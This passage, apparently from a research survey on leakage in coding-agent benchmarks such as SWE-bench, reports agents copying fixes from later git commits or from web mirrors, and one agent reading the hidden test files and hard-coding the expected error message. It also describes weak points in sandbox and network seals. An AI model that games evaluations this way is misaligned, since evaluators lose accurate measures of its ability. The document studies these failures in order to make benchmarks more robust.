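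Their summary reports inflation of up to 6.9 points, but Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder Next, one of the open-weight models they tested separately, dropped much further, from 57.75% in the official images to 43.39% in the cleaned ones. It scored slightly above Opus 4.6 in the official images but seven points below it in the cleaned ones. Alibaba had published a score of 44.3%, which is close to the cleaned result.

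Gupta and colleagues also told four Qwen models to read a file's history before editing it. Under its normal instructions, Qwen3.5 27B had gained nothing from later commits, scoring 47.4% with them and 47.7% without. With the new instruction, it scored 55.5% in the official images. Qwen3.6 27B rose from 51.4% to 66.8%. Gupta and colleagues didn't test the new instruction in the cleaned images, so some of these gains could come from legitimate clues in older commits. But they attribute 23.1 percentage points of Qwen3.6 27B's score to leaked fixes, which is more than its whole increase, so later commits probably account for most of that increase.

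In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng and colleagues compared eight models with and without the later commits on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks from projects in languages other than Python. They used one harness, OpenClaw, and blocked all network access except the connection to the model. No model scored higher without the later commits. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, or 24 tasks, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 points and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. Each figure comes from a single run per condition, so the six tasks that Qwen 3.6-flash lost are weak evidence by themselves. Chance is less likely to explain why none of the eight models improved.

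Some problem statements in these tasks mentioned a pull request number, so the agent could look for the fix by searching for a commit that mentioned the same number. Rewriting the statements would remove that shortcut, but an agent could still find the commits in some other way.

*DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured agents' behaviour instead of their scores. Agents have to locate the faulty code in 120 bugs from distributed systems, which are programs that run across many machines. Software scans each attempt for the identifier of the original issue, which the agent should not know, and the researchers discard and repeat any attempt that contains it. The scan flagged 102 of GPT-5.4's 360 attempts when later commits were present, and four after the researchers removed those commits.

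A flag shows only that an attempt contained the identifier. The agent may not have read the fix, and Jiang and colleagues give no before-and-after score. The identifier could also come from the model's memory or an older commit, which may explain the remaining four flags. But the drop from 28% of attempts to 1% leaves little doubt that GPT-5.4 had mostly been getting the identifier from the later history.

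### Cursor's audit and the web

SWE-bench takes its problem statements from the original issues, so a web search for an issue's title is likely to find the issue itself, with a link to the pull request that fixed it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of how to reward coding agents, lists such searches among the shortcuts that agents take during training tasks. Agents also fetch patches directly or reconstruct a future fix from the repository's history.

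Jain's study measures how often this happens when agents have access to both the web and the repository's history. For the study, Cursor built an AI auditor and gave it 731 SWE-bench Pro attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The auditor could see the problem statement and everything the agent did, but not whether the patch passed. It found that the agent had located the merged pull request or the repaired file on the web and reproduced the fix almost verbatim in 57% of the attempts, and had taken the fix from the repository's history in 9%.

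The auditor classed 63% of the passing attempts as retrieved. Cursor then replaced the history with a single commit, blocked most of the internet and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

The 63% is much larger than the 14.1-point drop because Opus 4.8 often looked up fixes for tasks it could solve without them. In the open run, it solved about 55% of all tasks with a retrieved fix. If the whole drop came from those tasks, it could solve about three quarters of them without help. The audit is therefore informative about how the model behaves when the answer is available, but the score comparison is a better measure of how much looking up fixes raised its score.

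Neither figure is exact. Jain does not report how often people agreed with the auditor. Closing the web also removed documentation and other help unrelated to the fix, and the single commit removed the project's older history, so some of the 14.1 points may reflect the loss of legitimate information. Cursor also has a commercial interest, since its post recommends benchmarks made from private code, such as its own CursorBench. But the largest drop it published on SWE-bench Pro was for its own model.

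On SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor tested more models. The table shows each at the highest effort setting listed for it.

| Model | Open | Sealed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

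Leakage changes how models compare as well as their scores. Opus 4.8 beats Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the open runs but by 6.0 in the sealed ones, so most of the apparent progress between the two models disappears. Composer 2.5 beats Opus 4.6 in the open runs but trails it in the sealed ones. Jain concludes that newer models retrieve answers far more often than older ones. That is true of the Claude models here, but GPT-5.5's score fell slightly less than GPT-5.4's in the sealed runs.

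The test environment itself can prompt an agent to search for the fix. One SWE-bench Multilingual task concerns a 2019 bug in jq, a command-line program for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed in the image, but the image dated from after the fix, so the installed copy worked correctly. The agent inferred that the bug was already fixed and looked for the solution. Another agent found a web page that mirrored SWE-bench, including the hidden tests and the gold patch. A third obtained the hidden test files and wrote the expected error message directly into its code.

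### Why studies of the same model disagree

Gupta and colleagues found that Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Pro fell by 6.87 points when they removed only the later history. Jain found that it fell by less than one point when Cursor closed both the history and the web. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 points when Zheng and colleagues closed the history, and by 1.6 to 5.1 points, depending on the effort setting, when Cursor closed both channels. Cursor's drops were smaller even though it closed more channels, so the number of channels doesn't explain the differences.

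Chance could explain part of this, because Zheng and colleagues ran each condition once, and Jain gives neither the number of runs nor a margin of error. But it can't explain all of it, because Opus 4.6 displayed the fix in 4.67% of the tasks in the transcripts that Gupta and colleagues collected.

More likely, the model searched the history in one harness and not in the other. Gupta and colleagues designed their harness to push models to gather evidence with tools instead of reasoning at length, which gives a model more chances to look through the history. The wording of the instructions can also matter. In their experiment with Qwen3.5 27B, one added instruction turned no effect into a gain of about eight points. Jain reports that models tried to retrieve the answer more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. Neither study ran Opus 4.6 with the other's harness and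 prompt, a test that would settle the question.

Harnesses also change scores for reasons unrelated to leakage. CAIS, whose setup hides the history and blocks GitHub, reports 56.7% for Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro with a simple harness called Terminus-2. That is six points above the cleaned score from Gupta and colleagues and almost the same as their score with the leak. Terminus-2 may suit the model better, or the model may have found some fixes on parts of the web that CAIS left open. With CAIS's protections, GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% in Terminus-2 and 54.7% in OpenAI's Codex harness, so a difference of several points between harnesses is not unusual.

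A drop measured in one setup therefore can't be used to correct a score from another. For example, subtracting seven points from a published result for Opus 4.6 would not give its true ability. The open and sealed runs have to use the same harness, prompt and effort setting. A sealed score can be used without an open run for comparison only if the seal keeps the agent from finding the fix.

### Pruning by ancestry or by date

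A builder who wants to keep a project's earlier commits but remove later ones can keep every commit dated before the base commit. Another option is to keep only the base commit's ancestors, which Git reaches by following parent pointers backwards.

The date rule can fail because commit dates don't reliably show which commits are ancestors of the base commit. Suppose that maintainers fix a bug on an older release's branch on 1 March, and the same fix reaches the main branch on 20 March. If the benchmark's base commit is from the main branch on 10 March, the date rule removes the 20 March commit but keeps the 1 March one, which contains the answer. The ancestry rule removes both because neither is an ancestor of the base commit. The date rule may also remove a genuine ancestor if a contributor's clock ran a week fast and gave the commit a date later than the base commit's.

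Ancestry avoids both mistakes because it doesn't rely on clocks. Each commit's identifier depends on the previous commit's, so a commit can only point to one that already existed. The rule is a little too strict, though. A developer working on 10 March could have found the fix on the release branch, but under the ancestry rule the agent can't. For most benchmarks, a rule that is slightly too strict is better than one that is too lenient.

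After choosing which commits to keep, the builder must remove the others. The vendor Superconductor describes a clean-up that keeps the base commit and its ancestors, deletes every other name, clears the logs and the usual temporary pointers, and then purges any data that nothing points to any more. Skipping any of these steps can leave the fix in the database. A builder can reduce that risk by starting with an empty repository and transferring only the base commit and its ancestors into it.

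### A repository with one commit

The simpler remedy is to discard the history altogether, which leaves no dates to compare or old names to remove. The builder deletes Git's database and creates a new repository whose only commit contains the files as they stood before the fix. Cursor and CAIS do this, and *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes the same method for security bugs.

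Some projects need their history to run, for example because their build tools read the version number from a tag. Cursor and CAIS therefore restore the original history when they grade the patch. While the agent works, CAIS keeps the history in a hidden folder inside the agent's container (its isolated environment), so an agent that searched the whole disk might find it. Keeping the history outside the container until the agent has finished would avoid this. So would grading the patch in a separate environment, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes.

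Reducing the repository to a single commit does not remove copies of the fix outside Git. The image may contain a later release of the project as an installed package, as in the jq task, or files built from newer code. Builders need to pin installed software to versions from the date of the task, or at least check that the bug still occurs with every copy of the project in the image. Otherwise the agent may read the repaired source in an installed package, which for a Python project usually contains the code in plain text.

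### Restricting the network

An agent that can't find the fix in the repository may still find it on the web, which was the more common source in Cursor's audit. Superconductor describes twelve runs, ten by Grok 4.5 and two by Composer 2.5, in which agents used GitHub's command-line program to look for the original pull request. The clean-up that removes later commits now also blocks direct web access.

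CAIS blocks five GitHub addresses and leaves the rest of the internet open. This stops the most obvious search, but an agent could still visit a mirror of the repository, a copy of the benchmark on another site or a discussion of the bug. The block also relies on a settings file inside the container, which an agent with enough permissions could change. CAIS warns that its safeguards may be incomplete and that stronger models may find other ways around them.

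Cursor takes the opposite approach and blocks all network access except to a list of package registries, the services from which programmers download software libraries, so that agents can install a project's dependencies. But a registry normally also offers the project's own later releases, which contain the fix. Jain describes the control as best-effort. A stricter version would block downloads of the project under test, or of any package released after the base commit.

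Zheng and colleagues block every network connection except the one to the model. This is the strictest of these arrangements, but the builder has to install every dependency in advance, and tests that contact outside websites may fail for reasons unrelated to the patch. Gupta and colleagues mention such tests in Requests, a Python library for accessing websites. Running the gold patch under the same restrictions would show which tasks they break.

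A model in a container that is otherwise closed to the internet may still be able to search the web. Some AI companies offer a search tool that runs on their own servers, so its traffic passes through the connection that the model needs anyway. The harness has to switch that tool off separately. Zheng and colleagues also tell the model in their prompt not to use the web, which makes the rules clear but can't replace the block.

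### When reading history is ordinary engineering

Many programmers would object to calling any of this cheating. They read a project's history all the time to learn why a line exists or when a feature stopped working, and an agent that never did so would be a worse engineer. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* gives a supporting example from bluemonday, a Go package that removes dangerous code from text that users submit to websites. The problem description hinted that the bug was a regression, meaning that something that once worked had broken. The agent decided to look in the history for the original fix, as a developer would have done. The fault lay with the environment, which included the upstream project's full history.

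The objection holds for past commits but not for future ones. On the day of the base commit, a developer could read all of its ancestors but not a fix that hadn't been written yet. An agent that learns to solve tasks with the help of older commits can do the same with new bugs, but it can't copy the fix from a later commit, because none exists yet.

An agent that thinks it is maintaining an old release is behaving sensibly when it looks for the fix in a newer version. Developers in that position do the same, and copy the fix across if they find one. But the benchmark reports its result as the ability to resolve an issue, not to find and transfer an existing solution. If the builders want to test whether agents can find and transfer fixes, they can say so in the task and give every agent the newer version.

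An agent restricted to material from before the fix can still sometimes find all or part of the answer. With a regression, an older commit may already contain it, possibly in a different file. In django-14725, the contributor built the final fix on a patch that someone else had published two years earlier, so the most useful source was legitimately available before he started. An agent that finds and completes such a patch has done real engineering work, but its success is weaker evidence that it could have designed the solution itself.

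The better remedy depends on what the benchmark should measure. A repository with a single commit tests whether the agent can work from the current code and the problem statement, while one with all the ancestor commits is closer to a developer's normal working conditions and keeps the awkward cases. Scores from the two are not directly comparable, even if neither contains any later commits.

Some tasks require the agent to search past commits, so the repository can't be reduced to a single commit. In one part of *SWE-Time* (2026), the agent receives a report of a regression and has to find the commit that caused it. *SWE-Time* ends the history at a cutoff chosen for each case and checks that the commit responsible is an ancestor on the right branch. It keeps the original commit identifiers and lets the agent inspect, build and test old versions, but hides the developers' conclusions about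 which commit caused the regression.

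## What changes when agents write the commits

The fixes in SWE-bench all date from before October 2023, when coding agents were rare outside research. Benchmark builders can avoid leakage from public training data by using fixes newer than a model's training cutoff. But AI coding agents now write some of these newer fixes, wholly or partly, and those may leak in other ways. The model under test may have written the reference solution itself, or its vendor may have received the solution before the public did.

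### How much public code agents write

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collects 932,791 pull requests that five agents (OpenAI's Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) had opened in 116,211 GitHub repositories by 1 August 2025. Only 2,807 of the repositories had more than 100 stars, and these received 33,596 of the pull requests. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) sorts this smaller set by purpose and counts 8,106 bug fixes, about a quarter. Maintainers did not merge all of these fixes, but benchmark builders make tasks from this kind of change.

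In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of agents in 128,018 GitHub projects and estimated that 22.20% to 28.66% of them used agents in February 2026. The lower figure counts projects with a visible trace, such as a file of instructions for an agent or a commit that an agent signed. The higher figure adds an estimate of the projects that use agents without leaving a visible trace.

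*Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) repeated the count in April 2026 and added projects created after August 2025. Of the 7,680 new projects with agent files, 73.23% also had commits signed by agents. Another 1,510 had signed commits but no agent files. If agents sign their work equally often in both groups, those 1,510 are 73.23% of the new projects that used agents but had no agent files, which would total about 2,062. Adding the 7,680 gives an estimate of 9,742 out of 12,794 new projects, or 76.15%, that used agents.

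The share of commits written by agents is more useful to benchmark builders than the share of projects that use agents, because a project counts as a user even if an agent wrote only one of its commits. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) measures the share of commits in the GitHub repositories behind the most-depended-on software packages, which resemble the projects in SWE-bench. Amplifying, which runs a daily index of coding agents, instead samples the latest public pull requests.

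| Date | What was counted | Share with signs of an agent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 127,670 older projects | 26.46% to 32.89% | Robbes and colleagues |
| April 2026 | 12,794 new projects | 71.83% to 76.15% | Robbes and colleagues |
| August 2025 | Commits to critical packages | 0.48% | *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* |
| July 2026 | Commits to critical packages | 5.32% | *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* |
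| December 2026 | 1,990 latest public pull requests | 17.8% | Amplifying (2026) |

The last figure is not very steady. A month earlier, Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) had reported 21% of 1,805 pull requests. A sample of the latest pull requests also probably depends on the hour it is taken.

Marked commits were also spread unevenly across the critical packages. About four in five of the active repositories had no marked commit all year, while ten repositories accounted for 40.8% of the marked commits. A benchmark made from recent fixes could therefore contain almost no agent-written solutions or many, depending on which projects its builders choose.

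### Signed and unsigned commits

All these counts rely on signatures. Some agents commit from their own accounts. Others add a line such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude" to the end of the commit message, or leave a recognisable branch name or a label on the pull request. An instruction file shows only that somebody set the project up for an agent.

A count that looks for only one kind of signature can miss most of an agent's commits. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code up to October 2025. Searching only for its account address would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Codex opened more pull requests than any other agent in AIDev, but they could attribute only 843 commits to it.

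Users can also remove the signatures. Claude Code lets them replace its credit line with any text, and Cursor lets them turn its line off. The default for crediting Copilot in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor changed in three consecutive releases, so a jump in the count may only reflect a new setting. Some projects tell agents not to sign. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined the instruction files in 22,854 popular repositories. Among files with rules about commit messages, 7.4% forbid crediting an AI and 3.5% require it. A language model classified these rules, so the percentages are approximate.

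Signatures occasionally cause overcounting too. For example, an "Assisted-By" line sometimes names a person. Careful counts include a check for this, and agent commits without signatures are almost certainly a bigger problem, so most of these researchers treat their totals as lower bounds.

Horikawa, Li and colleagues tested whether software could recognise agents' commits without the signatures in *Agent or Human?* (October 2026). They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories where agents had opened pull requests, removed the signatures and trained detectors on the rest. The best detector ranked a random agent commit above a random human one 85.9% of the time. However, agents had signed only 5.9% of the commits in the test, so even a low rate of false alarms meant that only 33.2% of the commits it flagged were signed by agents. It also missed half of the signed commits.

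If a benchmark builder has 1,000 candidate commits, 59 of them written by agents, those rates would produce about 88 flags. Removing the flagged commits would discard 59 human commits and keep 30 of the 59 agent commits. The true result may be slightly better, because Horikawa and colleagues had to count every unsigned commit as human, and some of the apparent false alarms may be unsigned agent commits.

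The detectors mostly recognised agents' commits by their long messages and large changes. In a typical repository, Claude Code's median commit message has 73 words, while the median human one has 10. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size from the same project and month, a detector that saw only the code ranked Claude Code's commit as more likely to be agent-written than the human one 53.3% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. An agent that wrote shorter messages would be very hard to recognise.

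### When the tested model wrote the reference solution

Suppose an agent, rather than Parth Patil, had written the fix for django-14725 and named the new option `edit_only`. If the hidden tests required that name, the model behind the agent might be more likely than other models to choose it in another run. If it did, the model would pass for a reason that has little to do with programming skill.

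This could raise the score as leakage does, although it isn't strictly leakage, because no information about the task has to reach the model. Neither an early training cutoff nor a sealed container would prevent it. As with memorised fixes, the effect should be largest on tasks whose tests check for unstated details.

A benchmark built from an agent's merged fixes can favour later models from the same family through its choice of tasks, even if they don't share the agent's style. Each fix is one the agent could produce, perhaps with a person's help, so the benchmark leaves out the bugs it failed to fix. A successor to the agent's model would be tested on tasks that its own family had already solved, while a rival model would not have this advantage.

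The same agent may also have introduced the bug. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed merged pull requests by five agents to see who repaired them. Of 263 pairs in which a later pull request fixed the agent's change, the same agent opened the fix in 69.6% and a person in 27.4%. But a shared author does not necessarily make such a task easier for the model, because a model that introduced a bug might overlook it again.

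"The same agent" here means the same product. Cursor and Copilot can run models from several companies, and a product such as Claude Code gets new models over time. The reference solution for a task labelled "Copilot" may therefore come from a model in the same family as the one being tested, or from a competitor's model. To study this properly, a benchmark builder would need the name and version of the model that wrote each solution.

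People also change what agents write, which should weaken any resemblance between reference solutions and model output. In one study cited by Horikawa and colleagues, 45.1% of merged Claude Code pull requests had needed further changes. But in another, cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, 61.4% of agent pull requests had no recorded human review, so many reference solutions could be close to what the model first produced.

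The hidden tests could reflect an agent's habits even more directly. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined 1.2 million commits from 2025 in projects set up for agents and found that 23% of agents' commits changed test files, compared with 13% of other commits. SWE-bench accepts only pull requests that change tests, so agents' fixes may qualify more often than people's.

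When agents changed tests, 36% of the commits added mocks, compared with 26% for other commits. A mock is a stand-in for part of a program, such as a fake mail server that records messages instead of sending them. Some tests with mocks check that the code called a particular function, so they reject a correct fix that uses a different one. A tested model has an advantage if it tends to call the same functions as the model that wrote the test. This advantage is an inference, because Hora and Robbes counted mocks but didn't check whether tests that use them reject correct fixes.

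The near-chance result for code alone is some evidence against a strong house style, at least one that a simple method can detect. But the detector was used to find general differences between agents and people, not to test whether two runs of one model make the same choices on the same issue, which is what would matter here.

### Coding sessions before publication

A coding agent that runs on a vendor's model sends the vendor parts of the code it is working on and the user's requests. For a bug fix, the session can include the problem description, failed attempts, test results and the final patch. All of this exists before the developer publishes the commit.

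Suppose a developer fixes a bug with an agent on 3 March, opens a pull request on 20 March and sees it merged on 10 April. A model with a training cutoff of 15 March would appear safe by both the pull request and merge dates. It could still have learned the fix if its vendor trained it on the session. The author date inside Git might reveal the earlier work, but it isn't reliable enough to rule out leakage.

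At least one vendor trains on user sessions. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* states that the model's training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, which captured how users interact with codebases and tools. Whether a particular session could be among that data depends on the vendor's terms and the customer's settings. Cursor does not report how many of the sessions led to public fixes, or how many of those fixes later became benchmark tasks, so the effect of this training on public benchmarks is unmeasured.

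If leakage through sessions does have an effect, it would not benefit all models equally. Any company that downloads GitHub can get a public commit, but only the vendors that handled a session, and any partners they share it with, have access to that session. The leakage could therefore change how models rank even when their training cutoffs are identical.

Coding-agent sessions also weaken the protection that private code offers. The startups that supplied private tasks for SWE-bench Pro keep their repositories closed, but a startup whose developers use coding agents sends some of its code to the agent's vendor. Benchmark builders who buy private code would have to ask which tools its developers used, and under what terms.

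### Grok 4.5 and CursorBench

Cursor owned both the code and the benchmark in the clearest known case of private benchmark code entering training data. It makes its benchmark, CursorBench, from its engineers' own work with agents. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) describes a comment by Cursor's Sasha Rush that an engineer's request becomes the problem statement and the pull request the engineer then submits becomes the answer. Agents have therefore probably written many of the reference solutions. The benchmark's AI grader accepts different correct answers, which should reduce the advantage of writing code in the same style as those solutions.

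In March 2026, Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) described this method as "completely avoiding train-set contamination", but it did not prevent contamination in a later model. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the release of Grok 4.5, which Cursor had trained jointly with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. In a footnote to its own announcement, Cursor disclosed that the training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of the Cursor codebase, and that this gave the model an advantage on CursorBench.

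Cursor called the exact impact "unclear". It left the CursorBench score out of the announcement, said it had removed the data for future models, and promised a larger update to the benchmark. But a separate Cursor product page includes CursorBench in its chart of Grok 4.5 results, so a reader could have seen the score without the warning.

How much the snapshot helped depends partly on its date, which Cursor does not give. A snapshot taken after a fix would contain the solution, while one taken before it would only make the model familiar with the project, as models tested on SWE-bench are with Django. That familiarity can also help. A snapshot of a large codebase could easily have both effects, since it would be newer than the fixes for some tasks and older than the fixes for others.

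The accident could also have affected a check that Cursor runs during training. For Composer 2, the company measured how well candidate models predicted its internal code and used the results to help choose among them. If it did the same for Grok 4.5, a model trained on that code would have scored well because it had already seen the code.

Cursor has since moved to new versions of the benchmark. Its *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports CursorBench 4.0 scores of 46.3% for Grok 4.7, 40.4% for Grok 4.6 and 51.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. These scores don't show how much Grok 4.5 gained, because the models and the benchmark version are both different. Cursor could measure that gain by comparing Grok 4.5's results on tasks fixed before the snapshot with its results on tasks fixed after it, using other models' results on the same tasks to check for differences in difficulty.

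### Detailed descriptions and published runs

Agents' long commit messages may make ordinary leakage worse. A 73-word message has room to explain the cause of a bug and the reason for the change, while a 10-word one usually doesn't. The longer message would reveal more to a model trained on commit histories and to an agent that found the commit during a test.

Issues could have the same problem. An agent that investigates a bug before opening an issue may name the faulty function or propose a patch, and a benchmark builder who copies the issue would give that information to every tested model. The long messages that Horikawa and colleagues measured are commit messages, so it is a guess that agents' issues are also more revealing.

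Projects' instructions may add detail to pull requests. In Zarzycki's census, 27.2% of the files with rules about pull request descriptions require a test plan or evidence of testing, and 23.3% require links to related issues or pull requests. A test plan can describe what the hidden tests check. A link helps benchmark builders match the fix to its issue, but it also helps an agent searching for the answer. The added detail may be limited in benchmarks because they usually keep only merged changes, and *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that rejection was associated with long-windedness and complexity in a study of 1,293 security-related pull requests by agents.

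Agents can also create new copies of an answer by solving the benchmark. A developer who tries an agent on SWE-bench tasks may publish the resulting repository, with a working patch for each solved task. This can happen almost automatically because some tools commit as they work. Khosravani and Mockus found 385,668 commits with the standard message that Replit, an online programming service, adds when it saves generated code. They did not check whether any of these commits solved benchmark tasks.

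Such a copy would be hard to find. The agent's patch may work without resembling the gold patch, so a search for the gold patch, like BenchChecker's, would miss it. Its commit date would be the date of the run, which could be years after the original fix. A new model could learn the answer from the copy even if its developer had removed the original repository from the training data.

### A comparison that would measure the effect

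The studies of agent-authored commits described here count the commits, examine their contents or follow their repairs. None of them compares models' pass rates on tasks grouped by who wrote the fix. Such a comparison would need tasks from the same projects and months, some with fixes by model A and others with fixes by model B. Both models would attempt every task under the same conditions.

Let P(A, a) be model A's pass rate on the tasks that A fixed and P(A, b) its pass rate on those that B fixed, with P(B, a) and P(B, b) defined in the same way. The combined home advantage is then

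H = [P(A, a) − P(B, a)] − [P(A, b) − P(B, b)]

If A beats B by 10 points on A's tasks but trails by 2 points on B's, H is 12 points, or an average advantage of 6 points for each model on its own tasks. Differences in overall difficulty largely cancel out because both models attempt the same tasks, and so does any general advantage one model has over the other.

A positive H would show that models do better on their own fixes, but not why. The cause could be shared habits, the selection of bugs that each model could already solve, or training on the original sessions. To isolate habits, researchers could run two open-weight models on their own computers, so that no session reaches a vendor. Each model would write a fix and tests for the same issues. Both models would then attempt the issues again, and researchers would run both sets of tests on each new attempt. If model A's correct fixes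 failed B's tests more often than A's, and B's correct fixes failed A's tests more often than B's, shared habits would be the likely reason.

Only a vendor can check directly for leakage through sessions. It could search its training data for the patches in a new benchmark and report how many it found, with the dates of the sessions. A match would show that the model was exposed to the patch, and rerunning the benchmark without the matched tasks would give a first indication of how much those tasks affected the score.

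The comparison also needs many tasks. If the two models get different results on one task in five, measuring H to within 5 points takes roughly 600 tasks for each author, or 1,200 in total. SWE-bench kept about 2.5% of the pull requests it collected. At that rate, the 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev's more popular repositories would yield about 830 tasks, divided among five agents. Agents have written much more code since AIDev's collection ended in August 2025, so there may now be enough suitable fixes, if researchers can establish which model wrote each one.

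## Pass rates before and after the training cutoff

If training leakage raises a model's score, the model should do better on tasks from before its training cutoff than on later ones. Researchers who can't see the training data often look for leakage by checking for this gap.

### The pre/post gap

To run this test, researchers date each task, split the tasks at the model's training cutoff and subtract the later pass rate from the earlier one. If the model solves k₁ of n₁ tasks from before the cutoff and k₂ of n₂ tasks from after it, the pre/post gap is

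G = k₁/n₁ − k₂/n₂

The pass rate on tasks from after the cutoff estimates how well the model does without training leakage. If the tasks from before and after the cutoff are alike in every other way, the difference between their pass rates, G, is the number of percentage points that leakage adds to the earlier rate. The two groups are rarely that similar. Changes in task difficulty and the model's legitimate knowledge of code from around its cutoff (recency) can also create or hide a gap.

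Even widespread leakage may produce only a small gap, because it adds points only on tasks that the model would otherwise fail. If a model remembers the fixes for 10% of the earlier tasks and could have solved half of those anyway, leakage adds 5 points. Chance can easily produce a difference of that size. With p₁ and p₂ as the two pass rates, the 95% margin of error for G is about

±1.96 · √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

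Suppose a model solves 240 of 400 tasks from before the training cutoff and 104 of 200 from after it. The gap in pass rates is 8 percentage points, but the margin of error is 8.4 points, so there may be no real difference. For pass rates near 50%, measuring the gap to within 5 points takes nearly 800 tasks on each side of the cutoff.

Two problems described earlier can shrink the gap between pass rates before and after the cutoff. A task dated by when its fix was merged can count as new even though the fix was already public, as with django-14725. If agents can look up fixes during the test, they can also solve later tasks that way, so remembering a fix gives them less of an advantage on earlier ones.

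### Three comparisons based on dates

Papers often present other comparisons as equivalent to the gap between pass rates before and after the training cutoff, but these comparisons differ in what else can change along with the model's exposure to the fixes.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What else can change |
|---|---|---|
| One model on tasks from before and after its cutoff | The model and, ideally, the projects and harness | Difficulty, recency |
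| Several models with different cutoffs on the same tasks | The tasks | The models' general ability |
| One model on an old benchmark and a fresh one | The model | Projects, size of fixes, screening of tasks, sometimes the harness |

Comparing an old benchmark with a fresh one is the easiest method, since it doesn't require a date for each task, and it usually produces the largest differences. It is also the hardest to interpret, because a model may score lower on the fresh benchmark only because nobody has removed the unfair tasks from it.

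### Results by year on SWE-bench

Jimenez and colleagues made the first such comparison on SWE-bench in 2023. They gave each model the files that the gold patch changes, asked for a patch, and compared results for pull requests from before 2023 with results for later ones. Claude 2, the best model, solved 4.87% of the earlier tasks and 4.23% of the later ones. ChatGPT-3.5 did slightly better on the later tasks. GPT-4 fell from 1.96% to zero, but they had tested it on only a quarter of the benchmark, which included about 60 later tasks. At its earlier rate, it would have solved about one of them.

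Jimenez and colleagues also grouped the tasks by the year of the issue. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) includes a similar table for an early coding agent on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 simpler SWE-bench tasks. The table below combines the two, with all years before 2020 in one row.

| Year | SWE-bench tasks | Claude 2 | SWE-bench Lite tasks | SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo | SWE-agent with Claude 3 Opus |
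|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 244 | 4.5% | 30 | 23.3% | 13.3% |
| 2022 | 395 | 4.1% | 57 | 21.1% | 17.5% |
| 2021 | 383 | 4.2% | 42 | 23.8% | 11.9% |
| 2020 | 427 | 5.2% | 66 | 10.6% | 7.6% |
| Before 2020 | 691 | 5.5% | 105 | 17.1% | 10.5% |

No model shows a consistent trend in pass rate. Jimenez and colleagues took this to support their view that models can't reliably solve the tasks by memorising code. Yang and colleagues presented their table as a check on whether the benchmark had leaked.

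Neither table supports much of a conclusion about leakage. Claude 2 solved only 11 of the 244 tasks from 2023, so its gap of 0.64 points has a margin of error of nearly 3 points. Leakage could have contributed more than half of its score on the earlier tasks, and the gap could still have been as small as the one Jimenez and colleagues found.

The years also don't match the models' cutoffs. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) reports that ChatGPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so the "before 2023" group includes more than a year of tasks that the model could not have seen. GPT-4 Turbo's training data ended in April 2023, so at most 30 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite could be new to it. Nearly every row in the GPT-4 Turbo column covers fixes that were public before the cutoff. The model's pass rate could have been flat from year to year even if all of those fixes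 had leaked equally.

### Newer tasks from 2024

Aleithan and colleagues then collected tasks that none of their models should have seen in training. Their benchmark, SWE-Bench+, has 548 tasks from issues opened between November 2023 and August 2024. The tasks come from 11 of the 12 SWE-bench projects. Django is missing because it tracks its issues outside GitHub.

They tested two agents and two simpler systems that retrieve files and prompt a model for a patch. They also read every patch that passed the tests to judge whether it was correct. The table shows the results next to the systems' published scores on SWE-bench.

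| System | SWE-bench: passed tests | SWE-Bench+: passed tests | SWE-Bench+: passed and judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval with GPT-3.5 | 0.17% | 3.6% | 0.55% |
| Retrieval with GPT-4 | 1.31% | 4.2% | 0.73% |
| SWE-agent with GPT-4 | 12.47% | 3.6% or 5.8% | 0.55% |
| AutoCodeRover with GPT-4o | 18.83% | 7.7% or 8.4% | 3.83% |

The second column of results is calculated from counts of passing patches. It gives two values for each agent because the published total doesn't match the sum of its categories.

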